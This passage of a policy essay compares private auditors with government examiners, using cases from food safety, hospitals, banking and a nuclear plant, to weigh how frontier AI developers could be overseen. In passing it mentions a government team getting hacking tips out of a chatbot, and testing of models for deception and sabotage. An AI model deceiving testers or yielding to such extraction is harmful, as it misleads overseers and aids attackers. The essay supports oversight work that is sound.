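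### High scores before deadly food outbreaks

American food companies hire private auditors mainly because retailers and manufacturers want certificates from their suppliers. Buyers came to rely on these certificates when government inspections were infrequent, although no law transferred inspections to private auditors.

In 2008 the auditing firm AIB International gave a "superior" rating to a Georgia plant of the Peanut Corporation of America, which had paid for the audit. Salmonella from the company's products then made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company's own tests had detected salmonella about a dozen times, and it had shipped the food anyway. State inspectors had also visited the plant repeatedly and reported only minor problems.

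Nestlé reached a different conclusion after sending its own auditors to the peanut company's plants in 2002 and 2006, and it refused to buy from them. Nestlé would have suffered if contaminated peanuts had reached its customers, so its auditors had a better reason to be strict. This supports the proposals to have insurers or business customers pay for AI audits, at least for dangers that would cost them money.

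At Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, the weakness was in the audit standard. In July 2011 an auditor gave the farm's packing operation 96 points out of 100. A listeria outbreak linked to its melons killed 33 people over the following months. The auditor had noticed that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant but did not treat this as a serious failing, because the standard did not require disinfectant. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended it, but the FDA had not inspected the farm before the outbreak.

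This was a compliance audit of an inadequate standard, much like a clean report on the invented AI company's multiple-choice virus test. A better standard might have prevented the mistake, but paying the auditor from a public fund would not have.

Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act in December 2010, after the peanut outbreak but before the melon one. The act requires food businesses to identify and control hazards and sets minimum frequencies for government inspections. It also created a programme under which the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit private certifiers. Audits under the programme must be unannounced, and a certifier that finds a serious risk to public health must tell the FDA immediately. But the programme covers only foreign suppliers, so it would not have applied to the peanut company or the melon farm.

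### Hospitals that can choose either kind of inspector

American hospitals offer the closest thing to a direct comparison. A hospital must meet federal standards to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. It can pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to confirm that it meets them, or have state government surveyors do so.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state surveyors had reviewed, using the records of more than four million patients aged 65 or over.

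| Outcome | Privately accredited hospitals | State-surveyed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Patients rated accredited hospitals slightly lower than state-surveyed ones. The difference in deaths from medical conditions was not statistically significant by the study's threshold, but the small difference in readmissions was. Hospitals also choose which kind of inspector to use, and those that rely on state surveyors tend to be smaller and more rural. The study therefore gives no good reason to think either kind of inspector makes patients much safer than the other.

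Accreditors look worse in government re-checks of their work. Medicare has state surveyors re-inspect a sample of hospitals soon after the private review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 500 of these re-checks from 2000 to 2002. State surveyors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those, or 78 per cent. The state surveyors also missed some problems that the Joint Commission found.

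The two findings are compatible. Many of the missed deficiencies concerned the hospital building, including fire safety, and a blocked fire exit does not affect the death rate until there is a fire. Similar death rates at the two groups of hospitals are therefore little evidence of how well either kind of inspector guards against rare disasters, which are the main concern with frontier AI.

The GAO also found that Medicare officials could do little about the Joint Commission's failures, because the law guaranteed the organisation's role. Congress ended that special status in 2008, and the Joint Commission has since had to apply for government approval like its competitors. In 2024 Medicare officials proposed limits on the consulting that accreditors sell to the hospitals they review.

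### Weighing the disasters against the alternatives

Disasters are a biased sample of private certification. Investigators examine the certificates of tankers that sink, but not those of the thousands that arrive safely. The building and food cases can therefore show how certification fails, but not how often. The shipping figures and hospital re-checks are better evidence of frequency, but their results differ. Port inspectors seldom blame the largest ship certifiers for serious faults, while state surveyors found that the main hospital accreditor had failed to identify most of the hospitals with serious problems.

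The fair comparison for private certifiers is with the inspectors a government would have employed given its budget and priorities, and there might have been too few of them. The council's inspectors failed at Grenfell, state inspectors failed at the peanut plant, and no federal inspector had visited the melon farm.

But outsourcing can also leave a government less able to inspect later. Australian councils lost inspectors as private surveyors took their work, and English councils struggled to keep experienced staff. After 20 or 30 years, neither country could easily return to public inspection. Governments have fewer AI inspectors to lose, but if a law assigned all examinations to private auditors, governments could have little reason to hire their own.

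Private certification seems to have worked best in shipping, where government inspectors regularly check the ships themselves, publish each certifier's results and inspect the clients of poor certifiers more often. Australia had almost none of this while private surveyors were taking over. The comparison cannot prove that the checks made the difference, because the industries differ in many other ways, but it fits the evidence from Gujarat that repeat measurements help keep auditors honest.

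An AI regulator would have too few audits to copy the rating system. The Paris authorities rate a society only after at least 60 inspections in three years, but five developers audited once a year would produce only 15 audits in that time. The regulator would instead have to rely on repeating parts of individual audits, which none of the American measures described earlier requires every year.

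## How well government examiners have performed

Examiners tend to spend most of their time at the riskiest firms, so simply comparing firms that get more scrutiny with those that get less could make supervision look harmful. The best studies, most of which are about banks, avoid this problem by using cases where the amount of scrutiny changed for reasons unrelated to the firms' behaviour.

### What happened when the supervisors left

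Until 1983, an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations in five states. These associations mainly made home loans. Texas politicians had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, and in September 1983 it moved there with a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors were left to watch almost 500 lenders, and supervision did not return to normal for about two years.

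*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered lenders in the five states with similar lenders elsewhere, before and after the move. The same federal rules applied to both groups, so any new difference between them probably came from supervision.

The lenders that had lost their supervisors put more money into risky property. The share of their assets in such property rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere on average, and by over 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, rose slightly, but only because of accounting devices. Excluding those, it fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to other lenders. The shift into risky property stopped in early 1986, when other districts agreed to send 250 staff for six weeks of examinations.

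Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the increase in risk-taking, although Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. The results were nearly identical without Texas, and lenders in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the five states had different supervisors and showed no such change.

Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the loss of supervision caused 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. A year before they closed, failed lenders in the five states were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to be below the legal minimum for capital. The remaining supervisors had therefore been slow both to restrain risky lenders and to close failing ones.

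This is strong evidence that some supervision is better than almost none, at least when companies have just entered a risky new business. It cannot show whether adding examiners to a team that is already adequate would help.

### Banks that received extra attention

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies the effects of supervision by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. The boundaries of the 12 districts date from the Federal Reserve's founding in 1913, and a medium-sized bank may be the fourth largest in one district while a similar bank is the eleventh largest in another. Supervisors' time records showed that roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict.

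The researchers matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The banks that received more attention had about 25 per cent fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and their profits varied about 40 per cent less. They grew just as fast and were just as profitable. The difference in risk was largest during downturns, when bank failures do the most harm.

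The study has important limits. Bank failures were too rare to compare, so the researchers had to use bad loans and unstable profits as proxies. They excluded the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank resembled them. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which itself supervises banks. They acknowledge that differences in local competition might explain part of the result.

Examiners' physical presence also seems to matter. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* reports that after a regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more and increased their risk of failure. Shin reports in *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* that when examinations moved off-site during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks far from a supervisor's office took more risk than those nearby. These findings are a reason not to rely entirely on remote access when examining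 AI developers.

### Two examiners, one bank

Examiners can apply the same rules very differently. Many American banks hold a state charter, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare the ratings each kind of examiner gave the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study's sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

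Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Strictness alone does not prove better judgement, but states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. A later version of the paper that reported these findings also found that a state's leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe trouble at that bank.

In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences to capture by the industry and to the characteristics of the staff. In the later version, they emphasised state regulators' smaller resources and concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. A state that depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes might have a similar reason to be lenient with them.

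### Letting inspectors choose where to look

Gujarat's pollution regulator also took part in an experiment on its own inspectors, separate from the one on private auditors described earlier. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send its staff. The study covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary.

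The programme succeeded by the usual measures of activity, but plants improved their compliance only slightly. Plants in the group were more than twice as likely as others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution limits, yet the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they had concentrated on those they expected to pollute the most. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues built a model of these choices and estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

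This supports Wills's case for giving examiners discretion, although the estimate comes from simulations. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so inspectors could have done even better with good measurements.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 shows that supervision can fail at a bank that examiners know well. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo uses the collapse to ask whether such failures are likely to recur. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis.

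Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, and many of its customers were technology start-ups. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

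The supervisors missed the most serious danger. Nothing in the records published by the Federal Reserve suggests that they understood how much SVB could lose on its bonds, or how quickly customers from a single industry might withdraw their deposits. They seem to have been reassured by the US government's backing of the bonds, although this did not protect the bonds' market price. SVB's reported capital was well above the legal minimum because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion in equity, but at market prices the figure was about minus $3 billion.

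The supervisors did notice other problems but failed to get them fixed. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank planned for withdrawals. According to the Federal Reserve's own 2023 review, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks. In the summer of 2022 supervisors began preparing a memorandum of understanding, a stronger measure, but had not issued it by the following March. When the bank's models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions rather than its business, and Tarullo can hardly imagine a clearer warning.

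The reasons for the delay are only partly known. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. But published records rarely show whether individual supervisors wanted to go further and were overruled.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. A supervisor who had waited for proof of serious harm would have had two days to act.

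### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised water.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the plant while this was happening. They knew about some of the symptoms, including boric acid deposits and rust that kept clogging air filters, but did not recognise them as signs of severe corrosion. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections had given the agency inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The operator, FirstEnergy, had also misled the NRC about how well it had examined the lid, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million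 to avoid prosecution.

The NRC could have found the damage sooner. In August 2001, after cracks appeared in similar reactors, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown it had planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

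The NRC's own risk estimate also supported closing the plant. Nuclear regulators estimate core damage frequency, the chance per year that an accident will seriously damage a reactor's fuel. The Government Accountability Office found that the NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse was too low, but still above the level the agency generally accepted.

The two failures at Davis-Besse called for different remedies. Better training might have helped inspectors understand the rust, but it would have done less to keep concern about the company's costs from influencing the shutdown order. The agency needed a rule on when a plant must close, or a requirement to justify any exception in writing, to prevent that.

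### Are examiners too interested in process?

Bankers have long complained that examiners focus too much on committees and paperwork, and the current leaders of the US bank regulators largely agree. Tarullo reports that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to "processes" and "documentation". Since November 2025, a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity has been able to count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are rated deficient.

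SVB gives this view some support. Its supervisors spent much of their effort on how the bank managed the risk of withdrawals, and too little on whether it could survive them. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes impose their preferred procedures on banks that have equally good ones. But he considers the new policy badly misguided, because poor processes can make a bank's financial figures unreliable. SVB's reported capital looked healthy until shortly before the bank failed.

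Tarullo thinks the main problem is how agencies manage their own examiners. Leaders cannot watch everything examiners do, so they issue lists of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, but one who raises an unlisted concern may annoy superiors and, if those superiors reject it, lose authority with the bank. The bank will probably not fail for years, if ever, but the damage to the examiner's career could be immediate. Examiners may therefore write up minor faults on the list and miss a serious unlisted danger.

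Outside pressure also tends to make examiners more lenient. A bank that thinks its examiners are too strict can complain to their superiors or to Congress, but the public usually can't tell when examiners are too lax. When regulators proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending in 2006, members of both parties objected that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

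Tarullo worries less about examiners who hope to work for a bank, since banks have reason to hire the most rigorous people. If he is right, the waiting periods that Wills and ARI propose would address a smaller problem than slow approvals and rigid priorities. Tarullo suggests naming the officials who must decide on an examiner's request for stronger action, and giving them deadlines.

He still thinks that supervision is "usually fairly effective" when an agency's leaders support it, and that removing it would require much stricter rules for every bank. But he argues that it will sometimes fail badly even under leaders who want it to be rigorous.

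### Examining a company whose risk nobody can measure

Regulators cannot observe how likely a bank is to fail. As Tarullo explains, rules therefore set limits on what they can observe, such as capital, and supervisors look for ways a bank is riskier than those figures suggest. AI has no agreed equivalent of a bank's capital or a reactor's core damage frequency. A model's test scores come closest, but developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds, and the invented company's virus test measured only recall.

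This makes the dispute over process harder to settle for AI. Examiners can easily check whether a committee met and kept minutes, so they may spend most of their time on such checks. At the invented company, they could perfect the release committee's paperwork while the model could still coach a novice through dangerous laboratory work. But ignoring process would be just as risky, because the company's failure to report a score of 83 was a process failure that hid evidence of danger. Examiners would therefore need to check both the process and the models.

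The lack of a measure like bank capital also makes it harder to force officials to act. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress required bank regulators to take certain steps when a bank's capital fell below set levels. An AI law could instead use events as triggers, for example by requiring examiners to open a formal investigation if a developer left out a test result, missed a repair deadline or released a model that had crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The last trigger would work only if the government also set minimum standards for those thresholds.

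Discretion would still be valuable, but examiners with only five to ten developers to oversee would mostly use it to choose where to look within each company. The Gujarat regulator's inspectors had at least a rough idea of which plants were dirty. AI examiners would need whistleblowers, incident reports and regular data on how companies use their models internally to get a similar idea of where to look.

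It would also be hard to tell how well government examiners of AI developers performed. Researchers judged bank supervisors by comparing bad loans and failures at hundreds of banks, but there are too few frontier developers for such a study. Repeat checks like those suggested for private audits could help by revealing differences between examiners, as rotating examiners did in banking.

Tarullo's most ambitious proposal is for bank regulators to build their own AI system to search a bank's records for unusual patterns. Examiners would investigate what it flagged, and their superiors would have to record their reasons for pursuing or dropping each concern. Career concerns that might influence an examiner would not affect what the system flagged. The idea might work even better for supervising AI developers, since so much of the evidence is in logs, but a government that built the system on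 a developer's model would be relying on a company it was supposed to examine.

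## Whether governments or auditors can find the experts

Examiners and auditors need to understand frontier AI well enough to question the people who build it, and most people with that knowledge already work for the developers. Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay is about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Britain has tried to hire such people for far less.

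### Britain's AI Security Institute

Most staff at the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models, can earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is about a fifth of Thomas's benchmark, but generous for a civil servant. According to one of the institute's job advertisements, reproduced in ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, the advertised post is outside the usual pay framework for government digital staff and comes with a technical allowance on top of the basic salary.

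The AI Security Institute has attracted strong candidates anyway. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". In mid-2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. Between them, its chief scientist and its research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

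They have also done good work. The New York Times reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. One team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

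Low pay therefore does not stop a government from hiring excellent model testers, at least if it gives them interesting work and plenty of money for research. The British government has backed the institute with £360 million. Much of this probably comes from the 2025 budget settlement, which allocated the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

But the institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. People who accept much lower pay to test new models for dangerous abilities might not do so for supervisory work, such as reading a release committee's minutes. The institute still finds recruitment difficult, and a short-term appointment may end just as an examiner is getting to know a company.

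Some recruits also give up shares as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Developers pay many of their engineers partly in shares, so even an agency salary of $1 million a year might not make up for what they would lose.

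The institute has recently had to replace some of its leaders. An interim director was in charge in May. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time role at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham's government had also broken up the department that housed the institute. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models.

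### America's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration has since renamed, has much less money than its British counterpart. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), or about one-eighth of the British body's annual budget. At Thomas's benchmark, hiring ten engineers would use the full $10 million.

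CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its mind while he was still completing the paperwork to join. It appointed Chris Fall instead, and he resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent director (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third head of AI testing that the administration had lost in about a year.

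The government found an expert in Burns, who had worked at two leading developers. He agreed to take the job at CAISI, but the government then decided not to employ him. Higher salaries alone would not have prevented that, and other specialists may now wonder how secure a job there would be.

Conflicts of interest can also limit what a government's experts may work on, as with Paul Christiano, one of CAISI's best-known experts. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the government. When the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board, it described him as still a senior adviser at CAISI, where he would take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluation. This recusal deals with the conflict of interest but keeps him from the work for which the government most needed him.

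### How much Congress would spend

Members of Congress have proposed very different sums for federal AI experts. The June discussion draft included $100 million a year and special pay rules for CAISI.

On 25 June the House science committee approved a separate bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. It would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called the money "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap. He withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts CAISI would need.

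The FRONTIER Act, which followed four weeks later, does not mention CAISI. It creates an Under Secretary for AI Security in one line of definitions, with no budget or special pay rules. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum contents of developers' frameworks, the licensing of IVOs and the assessments IVOs must carry out. The office would also have to review incident reports and advise on emergency orders.

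Congress could still fund the office through an ordinary spending bill, but the Under Secretary would have to recruit staff and write the rules at the same time. If the office missed the deadline, developers would not know what their frameworks had to contain, and if it met the deadline without experts, the first rules might copy what developers already do.

### The EU and New York

The European Commission reported in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Because they included lawyers, economists and administrators and worked on the whole AI Act, far fewer would have been available to examine frontier developers.

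By September 2026, New York's office had announced one full-time employee, a compliance lawyer rather than a machine-learning researcher. That is a reasonable choice for an office that mainly reads reports, and some of his skills would also be useful in a governance review.

### The skills a governance review needs

ARI points out that a company may not respond when a test shows that its model has crossed a danger threshold, and that an examination can show that the company never ran the test. Testing and examination need different people. The table lists the skills reviewers would need at the invented company, which left a virus test score of 83 out of its summary for managers.

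| Skill | Use at the invented company | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing internal controls | Comparing the summary with the test logs | Accounting firms, bank supervisors |
| Interviewing | Questioning the head of safety and the engineer separately | Bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors |
| Machine-learning engineering | Judging whether a technical fault could have spoiled the missing run | Mostly AI developers |
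| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Repeating the virus test and designing a better one | Government institutes, specialist non-profits |
| Biology | Recognising that the questions measure only recall | Universities, national laboratories |
| Computer security | Checking how the company protects its model weights | Security firms, intelligence agencies |

Thomas's benchmark applies mainly to engineers. Governments already employ people with most of the other skills at ordinary public salaries. A bank examiner with some training could notice that a summary lists one test run when the logs contain three.

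Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, set a higher standard when he told Krywko that an audit team must have someone for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot check a role that none of them understands. This seems too strict for a compliance audit, where many questions concern dates, signatures and missing records. But when the head of safety at the invented company blamed a technical fault for the score of 83, reviewers without an engineer on their team might have had to accept that explanation. Chiodo's standard is more persuasive for an adequacy assessment, where reviewers must decide whether the company's own experts are wrong.

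A government team would therefore need a few very scarce engineers and more investigators, who are easier to find. The same engineers could cover several companies, though they would have to be available when a developer was about to release a model.

Governments have an advantage in subjects that involve secrets. The British institute has recruited from intelligence agencies, and private auditors would find it hard to match those recruits' knowledge of weapons and state hackers. But security rules also shrink the pool of experts governments can hire. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the American clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests. A 25-year-old American leads the British team that attacks models' safeguards, but an equally talented British researcher could not easily do the same job in Washington.

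### Who could audit a frontier developer now

The private auditing field is small and has more experience testing models than examining companies. METR, which has an estimated 21 to 50 staff, has come closest to a governance review with its assessment of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI systems, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. AVERI, where Miles Brundage works, led the research on how audits should be done.

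The list of contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* is a rough guide to who else might enter the market. It includes people from Transluce (the testing laboratory), SaferAI (a non-profit that studies risk management), the AI Underwriting Company (which works on insurance) and UL Solutions (a large product-testing firm). It includes nobody from a major accounting firm.

Even the best of these organisations have not yet shown that they can review a whole company. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Chiodo has audited many more companies, but experience with ordinary AI firms may not prepare an auditor to review a frontier developer.

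Accounting firms employ thousands of people who check internal controls, but few who could judge a test for dangerous abilities. Some also have business ties to developers. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's products, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its 470,000 employees. It is unclear whether such ties would breach the Illinois ban on financial interests.

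Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise could form consortia or hire subcontractors. For example, an accounting firm might examine the release committee's records while METR repeated the virus test. This seems the most practical way to staff an audit soon. But the two organisations would have to work closely, since the accountants might not realise that a missing run mattered and the testers might not know that it existed.

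Demand for auditors is about to grow faster than the supply of qualified ones, as the six companies in the September accord hire their auditors and the Illinois audits follow. If all six want a serious review, they will compete for the same few teams, and a company that cannot hire one of those teams may hire whoever is available.

### Whether auditors escape the pay problem

Auditing firms have several advantages over government departments in hiring experts. They are not bound by civil-service pay scales, and they can hire people more quickly, employ foreign nationals for unclassified work and bring in specialists for a few weeks.

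However, an auditor's income has to cover its salaries. The lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for a moderately thorough audit would pay only one engineer for a year at Thomas's benchmark. A basic audit would pay for about four to seven months of that engineer's time.

Frontier developers could afford much higher audit fees, but a developer that picks its own auditor has little reason to pay more if a cheaper team will satisfy the law. Until fees rise, specialist non-profits will depend, as the British institute does, on people who accept less money because they care about the work.

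Government institutes and private auditors also recruit from the same developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, as did Brundage, Leung and Christiano. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people move between developers and their overseers, but these examples include some of the most prominent people in the field. Their experience is a large part of their value, but it also means they may be reviewing former colleagues or hoping to work with them again.

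Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. In such a small field, it might work better only to bar reviewers from examining a former employer or joining a company they had recently examined, and let them work on other companies. An organisation with several clients would find this rule easier to follow than one built around a single developer.

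### Whether an understaffed state can license auditors

If a government cannot hire enough experts to examine developers, it may seem sensible to license private auditors instead. Licensing officials can study an applicant's plan over several months and consult outside specialists, without having to follow every company through the year. A professor who would never leave a university for a government job might spend a few days a month on a licensing panel.

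Those officials still need to recognise a bad plan. Suppose an IVO proposed to assess biological risk with the invented company's multiple-choice questions. An official who did not realise that the questions measure only recall might approve the plan, and every developer that hired the IVO could then pass the same inadequate test. An incompetent licensing office could therefore mislead the government about several companies, whereas an incompetent examiner would usually mislead it about only one.

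The failure would also be harder to notice. Legislators can see when an agency with too few examiners produces few examinations, but a licensing office with too few experts can still issue licences, and the IVOs will still send in reports every six months.

ARI therefore argues that a government must keep examining developers itself if it wants to judge private examiners. At first, government staff would do all the examinations. Once officials certified that enough qualified IVOs existed for a kind of risk, such as biological weapons, each developer would have two compliance reviews in that area, one by the government and one by an IVO the developer chose. Later, a second IVO assigned by the government could replace the government's team in most cases.

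The government would still carry out some examinations in every area. These would keep its staff in practice and let them repeat the IVOs' work and compare the results. A marked difference would prompt an investigation. Officials would also inspect IVOs and develop standards for new kinds of danger.

ARI expects a government to need private help because of the volume of work rather than a lack of competence. This may be true of a well-funded agency, but CAISI currently lacks the money and stable leadership to prove it. ARI's plan depends on Congress providing dedicated funds and freedom to hire, perhaps through the special pay rules of a national laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would require less of government staff because IVOs would do the examining, but the government would still need people who can tell a good IVO from a bad one within the Act's first 180 days.

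Illinois does not license auditors, so it can begin its audits without hiring any AI specialists. But it will then have nobody on its staff who can tell whether an auditor has done the job well.

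## What each kind of reviewer gets to see

A well-qualified reviewer can still miss a problem if the developer withholds the evidence. Government examiners can usually demand more evidence than private auditors, but they often tell the public less. American bank supervision has detailed rules about who may see which information.

### What banks and examiners keep secret

Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, the ratings examiners give a bank, their letters about its problems and the bank's replies. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, it does not include documents a bank writes for its own business, such as its risk committee's minutes, unless they reveal what examiners said.

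Confidential information from a bank examination belongs to the regulator, even when the bank has a copy. The bank may share it with directors and employees who need it, and with outside lawyers and auditors who agree in writing to protect it. The bank generally needs the regulator's permission to show it to anyone else, so it can't advertise a good rating or tell investors about a bad one. In 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman Sachs $36.3 million because employees had used such information to seek business from clients.

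Federal law exempts bank examination reports from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists cannot get them that way. Someone who sues a bank can ask a court for the reports, but the regulator can invoke the bank examination privilege, which protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not plain facts. A judge can override the privilege if the need for the evidence outweighs the harm to supervision. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so the bank cannot waive it.

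A company that shows its lawyer's confidential advice to an outsider normally risks losing the right to withhold it in court. Since 2006, federal law has let banks share such advice with their regulators and still withhold it from everyone else.

If the same rules applied to examiners at the invented AI company, which left a virus test score of 83 out of its summary for managers, the examiners' letter to the board about the omission would be confidential. If an investor later sued, the company might have to hand over the test logs, which are its own records, but the regulator could resist releasing the letter. The company could also show examiners a lawyer's memo on whether its public statements were misleading and still withhold the memo from the investor. The 2006 rule applies only to bank regulators, so Congress would have to write a similar one for AI.

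### Whether secrecy produces candour

The main argument for secrecy is that people are franker when their answers stay confidential. A manager at a bank may admit to an examiner that a risk model is unreliable, and the examiner can criticise the bank bluntly without frightening customers into withdrawing their money. The risk of withdrawals matters much less for AI, because developers have no depositors, but a harsh report could still hurt a developer's share price or show hackers where its defences are weak.

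Secrecy also protects examiners from criticism. Tarullo argues that supervisors' work is hard to monitor, which makes bank regulators less accountable to Congress and the public. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could not know that it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The public learned how slowly its supervisors had acted only after the bank failed and the Federal Reserve released its records. Publishing the findings earlier might have pushed the bank to fix its problems, though it might also have started the run sooner.

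The evidence on candour is thin, because nobody can observe what a bank would have told its examiners under a more open system. Nuclear inspectors publish their assessments every quarter and still work inside the plants, so close supervision does not always require secrecy. But they can legally enter and look for themselves, so they depend less on what managers volunteer. The operator of Davis-Besse still misled them about the reactor's condition.

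Secrecy also makes the recent changes in bank supervision hard to judge. Since late 2025 the Federal Reserve has limited which problems examiners may formally tell a bank to fix, and Tarullo cites a news report that the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. Outsiders can see how many staff there are but not which problems examiners have stopped raising.

### What auditors may see and repeat

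A private auditor has no general power to demand documents, so it needs a contract or a law that obliges the developer to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues report that under today's contracts developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Auditors also normally owe their clients confidentiality, so they may not share their findings unless the contract or the law allows it.

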